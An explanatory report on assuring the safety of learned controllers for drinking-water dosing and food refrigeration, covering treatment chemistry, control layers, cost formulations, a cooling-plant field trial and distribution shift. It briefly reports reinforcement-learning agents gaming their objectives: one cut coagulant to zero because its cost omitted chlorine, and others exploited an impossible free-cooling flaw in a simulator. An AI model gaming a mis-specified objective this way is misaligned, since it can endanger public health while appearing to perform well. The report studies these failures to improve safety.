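# Safety assurance of learned controllers in water treatment and food refrigeration

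## How water dosing and food refrigeration are controlled

Drinking-water treatment removes or kills disease-causing microbes in water from rivers, lakes and wells. Food refrigeration slows or stops the growth of microbes in food on its way to the kitchen. Both run day and night. Simple automatic controllers adjust the pumps, valves and compressors, and human operators set the controllers' targets.

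Researchers and plant owners have begun to use software for some of the operators' work, mostly to save money and energy. A learned controller is control software whose decisions come from a model or policy fitted to data. An optimising controller picks the action with the lowest predicted cost, whether engineers wrote its model or a computer learned it. Running a water plant can take up to 30% of a Canadian town's budget, according to Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023). Chen, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Holding the Cold*, put cooling and refrigeration at about 17% of the world's electricity use. But the chemicals and electricity also keep people from falling ill, so anyone who wants software to use less of them has to show that people will still be protected.

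### From raw water to the tap

The US Code of Federal Regulations defines conventional filtration as a series of processes including coagulation, flocculation, sedimentation and filtration. Disinfection is the final treatment step.

Raw water carries clay, algae, viruses and the cysts of parasites, many of them too small to settle on their own. These particles tend to have a negative electric charge and repel one another. The plant therefore adds a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together, usually a salt of aluminium or iron. Slow stirring (flocculation) brings the particles into contact, so they form larger flakes. These sink in a settling tank (sedimentation), and a bed of sand or similar grains catches most of what remains (filtration). Some plants use a membrane instead of a granular bed. At the plant that Janjua and colleagues studied, pumps pull the chemically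 treated water through a membrane, and several times a day the flow is reversed to clean it (backwashing).

Even a good filter cannot make up for incorrect coagulant dosing. The Government of Canada's *Guidelines for Canadian Drinking Water Quality* describe particle removal as highly dependent on the chemical treatment before the filter, and list coagulant dosing upsets among the causes of sudden spikes in turbidity, the cloudiness of water, which is measured in nephelometric turbidity units (NTU). Plants monitor turbidity because instruments can measure it continuously, whereas no instrument in ordinary use can continuously measure germs.

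Too little coagulant lets more parasites through. The Government of Canada cites a 2002 study by Huck and colleagues in which average removal of *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that causes diarrhoea, fell significantly when coagulation was suboptimal. Too much coagulant can give the particles a positive charge, so that they repel one another again and stay in the water. It can also leave extra metal behind, and over the long run it makes the filter less efficient.

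This stage failed in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, in 1993, when an ineffective filtration process at one of the city's two treatment plants let *Cryptosporidium* through. No learned controller was in use. *Costs of Illness in the 1993 Waterborne Cryptosporidium Outbreak, Milwaukee, Wisconsin* (Corso, Kramer and colleagues, 2003) gives the estimated toll as 403,000 people ill in an area of about 1.61 million, 4,400 of them hospitalized, and 69 deaths, mostly among people with AIDS.

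In the US, eCFR's *Enhanced Filtration and Disinfection* (1998) limits turbidity in surface-water systems serving at least 10,000 people. Water from a conventional filtration plant must measure 0.3 NTU or less in at least 95% of each month's readings and must never exceed 1 NTU. The plant must also record the turbidity from each filter every 15 minutes. However, turbidity is only an indirect measure of safety. The Government of Canada finds no universal formula for converting turbidity into an expected rate of illness, and warns in its guidelines that a filter can remove turbidity well without always removing pathogens adequately. Keeping turbidity low is therefore necessary for a controller to be safe, but may not be sufficient.

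Disinfection kills or inactivates many of the germs that the filter misses. Most plants use chlorine, and its effect depends on its concentration and contact time. Engineers multiply the two and call the product CT, so 1 mg/l for 30 minutes gives the same CT as 0.5 mg/l for an hour. Some chlorine, called the residual, has to remain in the water as it travels through the pipes, because germs can enter or regrow there. In the United States, eCFR's *Disinfection* forbids the residual in water entering a surface-water system's distribution network from staying below 0.2 mg/l for more than four hours.

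Too little chlorine leaves bacteria and viruses alive. *Cryptosporidium* withstands ordinary chlorine doses, so plants rely mainly on coagulation and filtration to remove it. The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *Table of Regulated Drinking Water Contaminants* gives 4.0 mg/l as the maximum chlorine residual and lists eye and nose irritation and stomach discomfort as the effects of exceeding it. Chlorine also reacts with organic matter in the water to form by-products such as trihalomethanes. The EPA associates long-term exposure to these above their limit with liver, kidney and nervous-system problems and a higher risk of cancer. The right dose changes with the temperature, flow and organic content of the water.

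### How a cold store moves heat

A refrigeration plant moves heat from a room to the outside with a fluid, the refrigerant, that boils and condenses as its pressure changes. Chen and colleagues describe the circuit for an industrial cold store. The refrigerant absorbs heat and boils in the evaporator, a heat exchanger inside the room. The compressor draws in the vapour and raises its pressure and temperature. The vapour is now hotter than the outdoor air, so it gives up heat in the condenser and turns back into liquid. An expansion valve then lowers the pressure, which makes the liquid cold enough to absorb heat in the evaporator again. Compressors use about 70% of the energy in industrial refrigeration, and most attempts to save energy start with them.

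Moisture from the air freezes onto the evaporator. The frost insulates the coil and blocks the airflow, reducing cooling capacity if it is left too long. The plant therefore has to stop cooling from time to time and melt the frost with electric heaters or hot refrigerant vapour. Each defrost warms the room slightly and adds heat that the compressors must remove later, so the plant should not defrost more often than necessary.

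Torbay Council, a local authority in England, advises food businesses that chilling stops bacteria from growing to harmful levels but does not kill them. During a temperature excursion, a period in which stored food is warmer than its limit, bacteria can grow, and cooling the food again does not undo the growth. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the law requires businesses to keep chilled food at 8 °C or below. The UK government's guidance, *Food hygiene for businesses*, advises setting the refrigerator to 5 °C or below so that food stays cold enough when the temperature varies. This three-degree difference is a safety margin between normal operation and the point where harm begins.

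Frozen food has a lower limit, for a somewhat different reason. *Council Directive 89/108/EEC* (1989) states that all microbial activity likely to impair a food's quality stops at −18 °C. *The Quick-frozen Foodstuffs (England) Regulations 2007* accordingly require food sold as quick-frozen to stay no warmer than −18 °C, with exceptions up to −15 °C for brief periods in transport and −12 °C in shop display cabinets. The limit applies to the food's temperature, but the recording instruments that the regulations require in warehouses measure air temperature. The two can differ for a while, and a controller usually receives only the air temperature.

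### The layers between sensor and operator

Control systems in both industries have layers, and the lowest is measurement. The water plant described by Janjua and colleagues produces 480 values every second, including membrane pressure, flow, acidity, temperature and turbidity. In a cold store, sensors measure room temperatures, refrigerant pressures and motor currents.

Above the sensors sit the local controllers. Each one compares a measurement with a setpoint, the target value for a dose, a pressure or a temperature, and adjusts one piece of equipment to close the gap. The most common kind is the PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative:

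$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int e(t)\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Here $e$ is the gap between setpoint and measurement, $u$ is the command to the equipment, and the three constants $K$ are tuned by an engineer. Suppose the chlorine setpoint is 1.0 mg/l and the sensor reads 0.8. The first term speeds up the dosing pump in proportion to the missing 0.2 mg/l. If the gap persists, the integral term keeps growing and speeds the pump up further. The derivative term, which many installations leave out, reacts to how fast the gap is changing and damps overshoot.

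Refrigeration often uses simpler control. Yang (2016), in *Online Combinatorial Optimization for Interconnected Refrigeration Systems*, describes the traditional scheme in supermarkets. Each display case has an expansion valve that opens when the air in the case rises above an upper temperature limit, closes when the air falls below a lower limit, and otherwise stays as it is. In Yang's simulations, the limits are 5 °C and 0 °C. A proportional-integral controller monitors the pressure on the intake side of the compressors and switches on more compressors as its output increases. In the simulation, the valves open and close almost in unison, even though the mass of food per case varies by up to 20% either way. The pressure swings, and the compressors start and stop too often. Yang attributes this to each valve responding only to its own case.

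These rules usually run on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads the sensors, calculates commands and sends them to the equipment in a short, repeating cycle. The PLC also runs sequences such as a backwash or a defrost, and it commonly holds some of the protective logic that stops equipment in an emergency. A supervisory computer above the PLCs displays and stores the readings, raises alarms and sends setpoints to the PLCs. Supervisory control is the layer that chooses those setpoints, while the local controllers operate the valves, pumps and compressors.

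In most plants, an operator chooses the settings. To set a coagulant dose, for example, the operator may try several doses in jars of raw water and see which jar clears best. Operators also clean the sensors, respond to alarms and shut the plant down when necessary. At the plant Janjua and colleagues studied, backwashing follows a strict schedule and a membrane test starts at 4:30 every morning, but people handle unscheduled maintenance and shutdowns.

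A local controller holds whatever setpoint it receives, including a bad one. For example, a well-tuned loop set to 0.1 mg/l of chlorine will deliver 0.1 mg/l precisely. Learned controllers mainly operate in the upper layers, which decide what the setpoint should be.

### Three degrees of authority

At the lowest degree of automation, the software only predicts or advises, and a person decides what to do. Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, study a learning agent that only predicts. At a membrane-filtration pilot in a treatment plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta, it predicts how membrane pressure and the temperature and turbidity of the incoming water will change. It takes no action that could influence the plant, and they tested it by replaying recorded sensor data in order. They describe such predictions as a step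 toward automatic control and mention chemical dosing rates and backwash schedules as variables that earlier work has considered. Software that only predicts or advises can do harm only if a person relies on it, but an operator who has seen many good recommendations may not check the next one carefully.

Software with more authority chooses the setpoints itself, within limits that engineers have fixed, and the local controllers carry them out. Yang describes an earlier refrigeration scheme of this kind, in which an optimiser adjusted the parameters of low-level temperature controllers, which continued to control the valves. This arrangement keeps the fast control loops working if the setpoint software stops responding or loses its connection, and it allows the PLC to reject a setpoint outside the permitted band.

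A wider band gives less protection. A river that runs clear under winter ice turns muddy in the spring thaw, so a band of coagulant doses wide enough for both seasons includes doses that are much too low for the thaw but would still pass the check. Software that only changes setpoints can therefore have nearly full control over the outcome, even if it doesn't control the pumps directly.

Software with the highest degree of authority drives the equipment directly. Yang's own proposal is an optimising controller that decides which expansion valves to open and how many compressors to run, using a physical model written by engineers and no learning. In simulation it used 7.5–8% less energy than the traditional scheme, because it took account of the heat that flows between neighbouring display cases, which separate thermostats cannot do. It also switched compressors 54–71.6% less often, which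 Yang attributes to a conservative compressor strategy that reduces swings in intake pressure. Chen and colleagues also compute compressor commands minute by minute, using models fitted to a month of data from a US facility, and they also tested their method in simulation. Yang's scheme removes the thermostat rule, so keeping the food cold depends on the optimiser, its model and its computer.

### Delays, buffers and mistakes that nobody can recall

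Controllers with the same degree of authority pose different risks in the two industries, partly because of timing. Janjua and colleagues report that a water treatment plant typically changes its chemical dose no more than once a day, that a change affects filter pressure within 30 minutes, and that damage from overdosing builds up over the long run. Software that evaluates a dose only by the next hour's readings will miss this long-term damage.

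The air in a refrigerated case changes temperature within minutes, and the food follows more slowly. In Yang's simulation, each case holds 200 kg of food with a heat capacity of 1,000 joules per kilogram per degree, and heat moves between the food and the air at 300 joules per second for each degree of difference. Dividing the food's total heat capacity by the transfer rate gives a time constant of about 11 minutes. If the air jumped from 3 °C to 13 °C and stayed there, food that started at 3 °C would pass the 8 °C limit in just under eight minutes. This calculation treats all the food as being at the same temperature, but real packs warm from the outside in, and a tightly stacked pallet of frozen goods takes far longer.

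Stored cold is the buffer that gives a refrigeration plant time to recover from a mistake. Chen and colleagues treat it like stock in a warehouse:

$$x_{k+1} = \rho\,x_k + q_k - q_{\text{in},k}$$

Here $x_k$ is the stored cooling at minute $k$, in kilowatt-hours, counted from the point at which every room is exactly at its temperature limit. The compressors add $q_k$, and the heat load, such as warm goods or outside air, removes $q_{\text{in},k}$. The retention factor $\rho$ is the fraction of the stored cooling that remains after each minute; some is lost because a colder room draws in more heat. Even with no new heat load, half the stored cooling would be lost in about eleven and a half hours if $\rho$ were 0.999, but in only 69 minutes if it were 0.99. In this model $x$ is also the safety margin expressed as energy, and when it falls below zero some food is too warm.

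Water plants also have a buffer, the tanks that store treated water before it goes to customers. These tanks maintain the supply while operators repair a fault, and they dilute the effect of a short dosing error. But if an error lasts long enough to fill the tanks with poorly treated water, adding properly treated water does not remove any parasites already in them.

The larger difference is that people have a better chance of catching a refrigeration mistake before it harms anyone. Under the UK guidance, a business may keep chilled food out of the refrigerator for up to four hours and must then throw it away. A warehouse full of spoiled stock is expensive, but nobody eats it if someone notices the temperature excursion before the food leaves. Water flows continuously from plant to tap, so people may have drunk it before anyone knows that something is wrong. *Dose-response relationships for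 environmentally mediated infectious disease transmission models* dates the treatment failure in Milwaukee to about 23 March 1993 and the shutdown to 9 April, more than two weeks later. Illness is a late sign of contamination. Naumova, Egorov and colleagues (2003), in *The Elderly and Waterborne Cryptosporidium Infection*, found that emergency visits and hospital admissions among older people in the city followed turbidity by five to six days, about the time the infection takes to develop.

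Recovery can also be slow. After a 2007 outbreak of *Cryptosporidium* infection in western Ireland, again without a learned controller, a boil-water notice stayed in force for 158 days and affected 120,432 residents, according to *Economic Assessment of Waterborne Outbreak of Cryptosporidiosis* (Chyzheuskaya, Cormican and colleagues, 2017).

A water plant also cannot always shut down safely. US rules let systems that disinfect without filtering shut off delivery to customers automatically when the residual disinfectant drops below 0.2 mg/l (eCFR). If the state finds that a shutoff would cause an unreasonable risk to health or interfere with firefighting, the system must instead have spare equipment and backup power to keep the disinfectant flowing. A cold store can usually go without its compressors for a while if its doors stay shut.

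## How a learned controller chooses a dose or a temperature

A change in coagulant dose takes at least half an hour to show in the filtered water, and a large compressor, once started, may have to run for an hour. Software that makes either decision must therefore estimate its later effects. Control engineers and reinforcement-learning researchers write these decisions in nearly the same mathematical form but solve them differently.

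### The decision problem

The state describes the plant at one moment: temperatures, flows, which pumps are running. The action is the command that the controller sends, usually a setpoint. Every step has a cost, such as the electricity used. (Reinforcement-learning papers mostly speak of reward, which is the cost with its sign reversed.) The horizon is how far ahead costs count, and the constraints are limits on the action or on what the plant does next. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives an action for each state. Designers look for the policy with the lowest expected cost that stays within the limits:

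$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad a_{\min}\le a_t\le a_{\max},\qquad g(s_{t+1},\dots,s_{t+H})\le u$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $c$ is the cost and $T$ is the horizon. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over uncontrolled events, such as the weather. The discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later costs count for less. The function $g$ gives the quantity that must stay below the limit $u$, for example the highest room temperature over the next $H$ steps.

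Software can check whether a setpoint lies between $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$ before sending it, but it can only predict whether a room will stay cold enough.

The horizon and the discount factor determine which harms affect the controller's choice. In *Improving Water Treatment Using Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis from the Drayton Valley pilot project, Liu (2022) first trained a dosing agent with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ and a three-second step. Half an hour is 600 steps, so a harm that occurred half an hour after the dose counted about 1/400 as much as an immediate one ($0.99^{600} \approx 0.0024$).

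### Coagulant dosing as a decision problem

Liu's later version of the problem has a state of twelve readings, among them the current dose, the water's temperature and flow, its turbidity before and after treatment, and the plant's operating mode. At each step the agent can raise the dose of polyaluminium chloride, the pilot's coagulant, by 0.5 ml per minute, lower it by the same amount or leave it alone. The dose must stay between 0 and 10 ml per minute. The other requirements are all part of the cost:

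$$c = A(\text{turbidity}) + B(\text{organic carbon}) + 0.1\times\text{dose}$$

The first term is zero while the filtered water stays below 0.1 NTU. Above that, it is 5 points plus 111.11 points for each further NTU. The second term is calculated in a similar way from an organic-carbon reading, a rough stand-in for free chlorine, which the pilot has no sensor to measure. The highest possible dose loses the agent 1 point per step, while water at 0.2 NTU loses it about 16, so an agent that can foresee cloudiness never scores better by saving chemicals and letting the water turn cloudy.

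The effect of a dose is hard to predict. When Liu raised the dose from zero to the maximum, the organic-carbon reading began to change after about 30 minutes and levelled off after about three hours. The formula also leaves out the clogging that excess coagulant causes, which can take days to appear. Janjua and colleagues point out that an agent may correctly learn that more coagulant makes water clearer and still choose badly, because a storm changes the turbidity at the same time.

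### A cold store as a decision problem

For the cold store, Chen and colleagues define the state as the stored cooling $x$, which is the store's safety margin, and the number of minutes each compressor must still run. Every minute, the controller either leaves a compressor off or sets it to remove an amount of heat between a minimum and a maximum. The objective is to minimize expected electricity use while keeping $x \ge 0$ at every minute.

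A compressor uses the least electricity per unit of cooling at full capacity. But frequent switching damages it, so it has a minimum running time, which is 60 minutes for the second compressor in one case study. Starting that compressor therefore produces at least an hour of cooling, some of which will be lost before the store needs it. A controller that planned only a few minutes ahead could not weigh this loss against the electricity saved by running at full capacity.

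Chen and colleagues calculate their near-optimal policy by working backwards from the end of the horizon. They give any state with $x$ below zero an infinite cost, so no energy saving can justify a warm room. Liu's penalties for cloudy water are large but finite, so with different numbers a big enough saving elsewhere could outweigh them.

### Equations, trained policies and learned predictors

Model predictive control commonly relies on equations written by engineers. The software uses them to plan several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, then measures the plant again and replans, which keeps small errors from accumulating. Van Schagen, Babuška and colleagues apply model-based control to drinking water softening in *Model-Based Dosing Control of a Pellet Softening Reactor*.

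Because the equations take their form from physics, engineers need data only to estimate some constants. Chen and colleagues estimated theirs from one month of readings. The main drawback is the engineering time required. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, note that someone has to build, validate and maintain a detailed model for each building. Plans also go wrong when the equations leave something out. The cold-store model, for example, adds up the stored cooling of all the rooms, so one very cold room could make the total look adequate when another room is slightly too warm.

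Reinforcement learning can instead produce a policy directly, typically a neural network that turns sensor readings into a command. During training, the software tries actions, scores the results and adjusts the network to favour actions that score better. This usually takes more trials than can be run on a working plant. Liu's second agent trained from scratch on the pilot and showed no improvement in 12,000 steps, or 10 hours. A version with three-minute steps seemed to do better, but Liu warns that it had only one short run and that luck or drier weather could explain the improvement.

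In the winter of 2021, the first agent learned to cut the dose to zero in all five runs. It was penalized only for the dose and for any turbidity above 0.3 NTU, and the water under the ice was so clean that a zero dose was the best answer to the problem as Liu had stated it. But coagulant also removes organic matter that would otherwise use up chlorine, and the penalty didn't account for chlorine. Each training episode also ended when the pilot stopped producing water, after about 20 minutes, which was too soon for the effect of a dose on the filtered water to count. The agent could therefore hardly have learned to connect a low dose with cloudy water, even in a muddy spring.

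Many researchers train policies in simulators for this reason. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues built one for chilled-water plants, largely from engineering equations, in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The simulator takes about 10 seconds to run five minutes of plant operation, so a year takes about 12 days. They called their accuracy checks "not exhaustive" and had not yet connected the simulator to a real plant.

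A learned model can also replace a slow simulator. In *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution*, Monsia, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to imitate EPANET, a widely used simulator of water pipes. They evolved controllers through selection and mutation, an alternative to standard reinforcement learning. The controllers read 17 chlorine sensors and two flow meters and inject chlorine at five points in the pipes. The team scored them on low chlorine use, few violations of the chlorine limits, even concentrations and smooth dosing. They left infection risk out of the score because contamination events were random and the method needed a score it could calculate at every step, so they assessed that risk only when evaluating the finished controllers.

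Policies also learn to exploit errors in the simulator they train on. In *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026) trained agents on simulated cooling plants for an office building. Whenever the simulator contained a physically impossible source of free cooling, the agent quickly found and used it.

Their results also show that such a policy can have trouble limiting a peak. In the case closest to a cold store, the plant could fill a tank with chilled water when electricity was cheap. The learned policy cut the weekly cost by 7.8%, compared with 6.3% for the best hand-tuned rule and 17.4% for a schedule computed with future conditions already known. Part of the bill depended on the hour with the highest power use. The policy's peak was 275 kW, barely below the 279 kW of a plant without a tank, while the hand-tuned rule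 kept it to 209 kW. Zhao and colleagues think the agent failed to connect its earlier decisions with that hour. Whether food stays below its temperature limit also depends on the worst moment, so a policy with this weakness could do well on average and still let the food get too warm.

A policy also has to learn its limits during training, often through penalties. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) gives its agent a large negative reward until it meets each constraint in turn. Someone has to decide how large each penalty should be. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get specific values for their buildings and decided against penalties.

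In another design, the software learns only to predict, from plant records, what follows each combination of state and action. A search then compares many actions and picks the cheapest one whose predicted results are acceptable. *Innovative approaches to greywater micropollutant removal* describes a model by Kim and colleagues that uses eight measurements of raw water to predict the coagulant dose and the turbidity after settling. They used it to look for doses that would keep the turbidity below 1.0 NTU, and to predict the effect of cutting the dose by 5 to 20%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid data and knowledge driven approach for determining coagulant dosing*, combined a predictor with feedback and expert rules in a working drinking-water plant. Its average error was 1.61% for the dose and 0.86% for the turbidity of the treated water.

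A model can predict old records accurately and still be useless for choosing actions. Operators raise the dose when the river is muddy, so high doses and cloudy water often appear together in the records. A badly designed model could therefore predict that adding coagulant makes water cloudier. And if the old controller rarely changed a setting, the records contain little evidence of what that setting does. Luo and colleagues found that their model often used only the state, not the actions, and still predicted well because most settings in the data never changed.

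More varied records make it easier to estimate how well a new policy would do. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) simulated a shop choosing discounts and used past records to evaluate other discount policies. With records from one policy, even a randomised one, a learned value model ranked the other policies no better than chance. With records from a mixture of seven past policies, the rank correlation between estimated and true value rose to 0.70. In water treatment, a tool from RLCore imports historical plant data during a "warm-up phase", according to WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*. How much the tool can learn from this data will depend on how much the operators varied their settings.

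### The DeepMind, Google and Trane cooling controller

Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the cooling company Trane, used a learned predictor to control real cooling equipment. Their 2022 paper is old for machine learning, but it describes each step of the method and the fixes it needed. They tested it at a university plant that chilled water for several buildings and at a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Both systems cooled buildings for people rather than food. The limits protected comfort and equipment, and small violations were acceptable.

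The paper calls the method reinforcement learning, because the software learned partly from the results of its own actions. It had no network that produced commands directly. Instead, it repeated this search every five minutes:

1. It read 50 measurements, which the engineers had selected from 176.
2. It generated about 100,000 candidate actions. Each one combined 12 settings, such as water temperatures, pump flows and the number of cooling towers in use, and satisfied all 59 limits on the settings themselves. Most candidates were close to the current settings.
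3. For each candidate, ten neural networks predicted 25 numbers covering the next 15 minutes. One was the average power use. The others were the highest or lowest values that 24 constrained measurements would reach.
4. It removed every candidate with a predicted value, plus a margin for uncertainty, beyond its limit.
5. It usually chose the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of cases it explored, choosing at random with a preference for candidates that looked cheap but uncertain.

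The system retrained the networks every day on the data collected so far. A month of operation provided only about 10,000 examples.

The uncertainty margin comes from disagreement among the ten networks, which together form an ensemble. They have the same structure, but each starts from different random weights and receives the data in a different order. They tend to agree about situations that are common in the data and to disagree about rare ones. If $\mu$ is the average of their predictions and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, a candidate passes an upper limit $u$ when

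$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

Luo and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, which adds one standard deviation to the average prediction. Suppose the chilled water must stay at or below 7.0 °C. A candidate with an average prediction of 6.8 °C and a standard deviation of 0.1 °C passes, because the sum is 6.9 °C. A candidate with a colder average of 6.7 °C but a standard deviation of 0.4 °C fails, because the sum is 7.1 °C.

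This margin is fairly thin. If the true temperature were normally distributed around $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, a candidate at the edge of the filter would break its limit about one time in six. Disagreement between the networks also misses some kinds of error, because all ten learn from the same sensors and history and can agree on a wrong answer. A search through 100,000 candidates tends to favour those that the networks wrongly rate as cheap or safe.

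Luo and colleagues state that the method satisfies the constraints on future measurements if the prediction model is correct. They considered an outright guarantee impossible because it would depend on future weather and on how the building responds. Only the 59 limits on the settings were certain to be met, because the software could check them before sending a command. A limit on food temperature would apply to a future measurement, so meeting it would depend on the prediction model.

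To test the learned controller, the team alternated it daily with Trane's rule-based controller for about three months at each site. They discarded the first two hours after each changeover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it stayed within the constraints about as often as the rule-based controller did. The rule-based controller was a fairly strong baseline because it had been tuned in preparation for the trial.

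The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment was running near its maximum and the controller had fewer options. Neither trial covered a full year. The team did not have time to test the parts of the method separately, so the results do not show how much the uncertainty margin helped keep the system within its limits. Rawat describes the evidence as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

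The controller needed a good deal of human correction. The engineers chose the inputs for each group of predictions by hand to make the networks respond to the actions. They also trained only on data from the learned controller's own operation, although they had about ten times as much from operation under the old rules. Before using a new model, they changed one setting at a time and checked whether the predicted effect matched what cooling experts expected.

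Choosing how many chillers to run was harder. A chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so turning one off was safe only if the others could carry the load for that long, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Luo and colleagues made this decision using rules based on expert knowledge and past data instead of the search. The order in which the chillers took turns had effects over several weeks, and the researchers left it out of the experiment. A cold store whose compressor must run for at least 60 minutes at a time would present a similar problem.

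Many corrections concerned the constraints. The building managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every limit in advance. One temperature limit was a nested formula of six other quantities. Sometimes the limits contradicted each other and left no candidate, so control went back to the old rules. The engineers also noticed the old controller doing things that the learned one was not allowed to do. They worked through these cases with Trane and relaxed constraints that proved too strict.

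Relaxing a limit is reasonable when it is stricter than the building needs. A cold store could relax a limit on pump flow after checking with the manufacturer, but it could not relax the 8 °C legal limit for chilled food, even if keeping that limit meant the search found no acceptable action.

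## When conditions differ from the training data

A learned controller keeps turbidity or room temperature within limits only if its predictions are right, and it learns to make them from data collected under particular conditions. Distribution shift is a difference between those conditions and the ones in which the controller now operates. Some shift is certain in both industries because rivers flood, membranes clog, refrigerant leaks and staff change their routines.

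### Kinds of shift

One step of plant operation consists of a state $s$, an action $a$ and the next state $s'$. The probability of a particular combination is

$$P(s,a,s') = P(s)\;\pi(a\mid s)\;P(s'\mid s,a)$$

and each of the three factors can change on its own.

$P(s)$ describes how often each condition occurs. It changes when a flood brings muddier water than any in the records. The coagulant may work as before, but the model must extrapolate beyond its training data.

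The plant's response to a command, $P(s'\mid s,a)$, changes when equipment wears or gets dirty, even if every sensor reading resembles the training data. In the cooling plants that Luo and colleagues controlled, chillers lose capacity over months or years as scale and dirt coat their heat exchangers, and become more efficient again as soon as someone cleans the exchangers.

The policy $\pi(a\mid s)$, which describes how the plant's actions depend on its state, changes when a learned controller takes over from the operators. The controller may choose actions that no operator tried in a given state, so there is no record of their results. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, call this a problem of data coverage and distinguish it from a change in the plant itself. The remedy for poor coverage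 is more varied data, whereas a change in the plant, such as a worn compressor, requires a repair or a new model.

Wibowo and colleagues also list changes in the sensors, in the reward and in the software that carries out the chosen action. In the cooling trials, recalibrating the temperature sensors, which drift over time, abruptly shifted their readings, and engineers repeatedly changed the code that passes the agent's actions to the equipment. None of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues selected had tested for either kind of change. When they tested three standard learning algorithms in small simulated grids, the ranking of the algorithms depended on what had changed. A dosing controller that copes with simulated storms may therefore still fail when the membrane clogs.

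The plant's response also changes when a controller moves from a simulator to real equipment. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) reports on a controller for the heating network of a research factory. The simulator's gas and electricity totals were within about 6% of measured values over two days. In simulation, the heating water fell short of its target temperature by 0.9 °C under the controller and 1.1 °C under the existing rules. On the real network, the shortfall was 3.5 °C under the controller and still 1.1 °C under the rules. The controller was 18% cheaper to run than the rules in simulation but 4% more expensive on the real network. These figures are rough because the real trial lasted only three days and the runs started from different temperatures. Still, an error of 3.5 °C in a refrigerator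 would exceed the three-degree gap between the setting the UK government advises and the legal limit.

### A year of river water

The 480 sensors at Drayton Valley produce about 15 billion readings a year. Janjua and colleagues used these readings to show how much a water plant's data can change.

The largest changes are seasonal. In midwinter, cold, clear water flows into the plant from under the river ice. The spring thaw, or freshet, then raises the river's flow, turbidity and organic content, and in early summer mountain meltwater and heavy rain bring a second and third freshet. By late summer and autumn, the data look much as they do in winter. A controller trained on records from August to February would have half a year of data but very little from periods of high turbidity.

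Other changes are brief. The range of valid sensor readings is different during a backwash, which lasts a couple of minutes, so Janjua and colleagues gave their network the plant's operating mode as an input. Their model predicted the rise in membrane pressure during an early-morning maintenance clean but got its shape wrong, because the pressure stayed high for much longer than in most of the training data.

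On some days, such as 31 May 2022, the turbidity of the incoming water followed a very different pattern from the surrounding days. Sensors also gather dirt and moisture over several weeks, which makes their readings noisy. The readings become steadier after an operator cleans the sensors, and a model may treat that change as a change in the water.

Many changes in conditions start outside the plant. Janjua and colleagues mention riverbed erosion, new farming practices upstream and a fire in the town that suddenly raises water demand. They conclude that capturing the full state of the system is probably impossible. They also scaled each reading to a number between 0 and 1 using the lowest and highest values from a previous year, so a record flood would produce a number above 1, outside the range used in training.

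### How dosing records mislead

The controller's own actions can cause a shift even when the river behaves as usual. Suppose a plant's records contain two kinds of day. On clear days the raw water measures 5 NTU, operators dose 20 mg/l of coagulant and the water measures 0.5 NTU after settling. On stormy days the raw water measures 50 NTU, operators dose 40 mg/l and the settled water measures 1.0 NTU. A model whose only input is the dose fits a straight line with the slope

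$$\frac{1.0-0.5}{40-20}=0.025\ \text{NTU per mg/l}$$

According to this line, every extra milligram of coagulant makes the water cloudier. A controller targeting 0.5 NTU would therefore cut the dose from 40 to 20 mg/l in a storm, which would also reduce chemical costs.

Suppose that at any given raw turbidity, each extra mg/l really lowers the settled turbidity by 0.05 NTU. The cut then raises the settled turbidity from 1.0 to 2.0 NTU, four times what the model predicted. Testing on the old records would not have revealed the problem, because the model fits both kinds of day perfectly.

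An obvious repair is to add the raw turbidity $r$ as a second input alongside the dose $d$:

$$y = a + b\,r - c\,d$$

Here $y$ is the settled turbidity and $c$ is the benefit of each extra mg/l of coagulant. This is still not enough to determine $c$, because dose and raw turbidity always rise together in these records. The true value, $c=0.05$, fits both kinds of day if $b$ is about 0.033. But $c=0$, which would make coagulant useless, fits equally well if $b$ is about 0.011. So does $c=-0.025$, which would make it harmful, if $b=0$.

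Engineers can find the right value only if the dose has varied while the raw turbidity stayed the same. If operators had dosed 36 mg/l one day and 44 mg/l another, both with raw turbidity at 50 NTU, and measured 1.2 and 0.8 NTU after settling, the difference of 0.4 NTU over 8 mg/l would give $c=0.05$. Real records contain some such variation because operators differ in their habits. Plants can add more by varying the dose slightly within a range they know to be safe, or by testing several doses in jars.

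### Heatwaves, iced coils, leaks and warm deliveries

Refrigeration records can be misleading in the same way. Compressors work hardest on hot afternoons, when the rooms they cool also tend to be warmest. A model without outdoor temperature as an input could associate high compressor power with warm rooms, and a controller using that model could cut the power during a heatwave.

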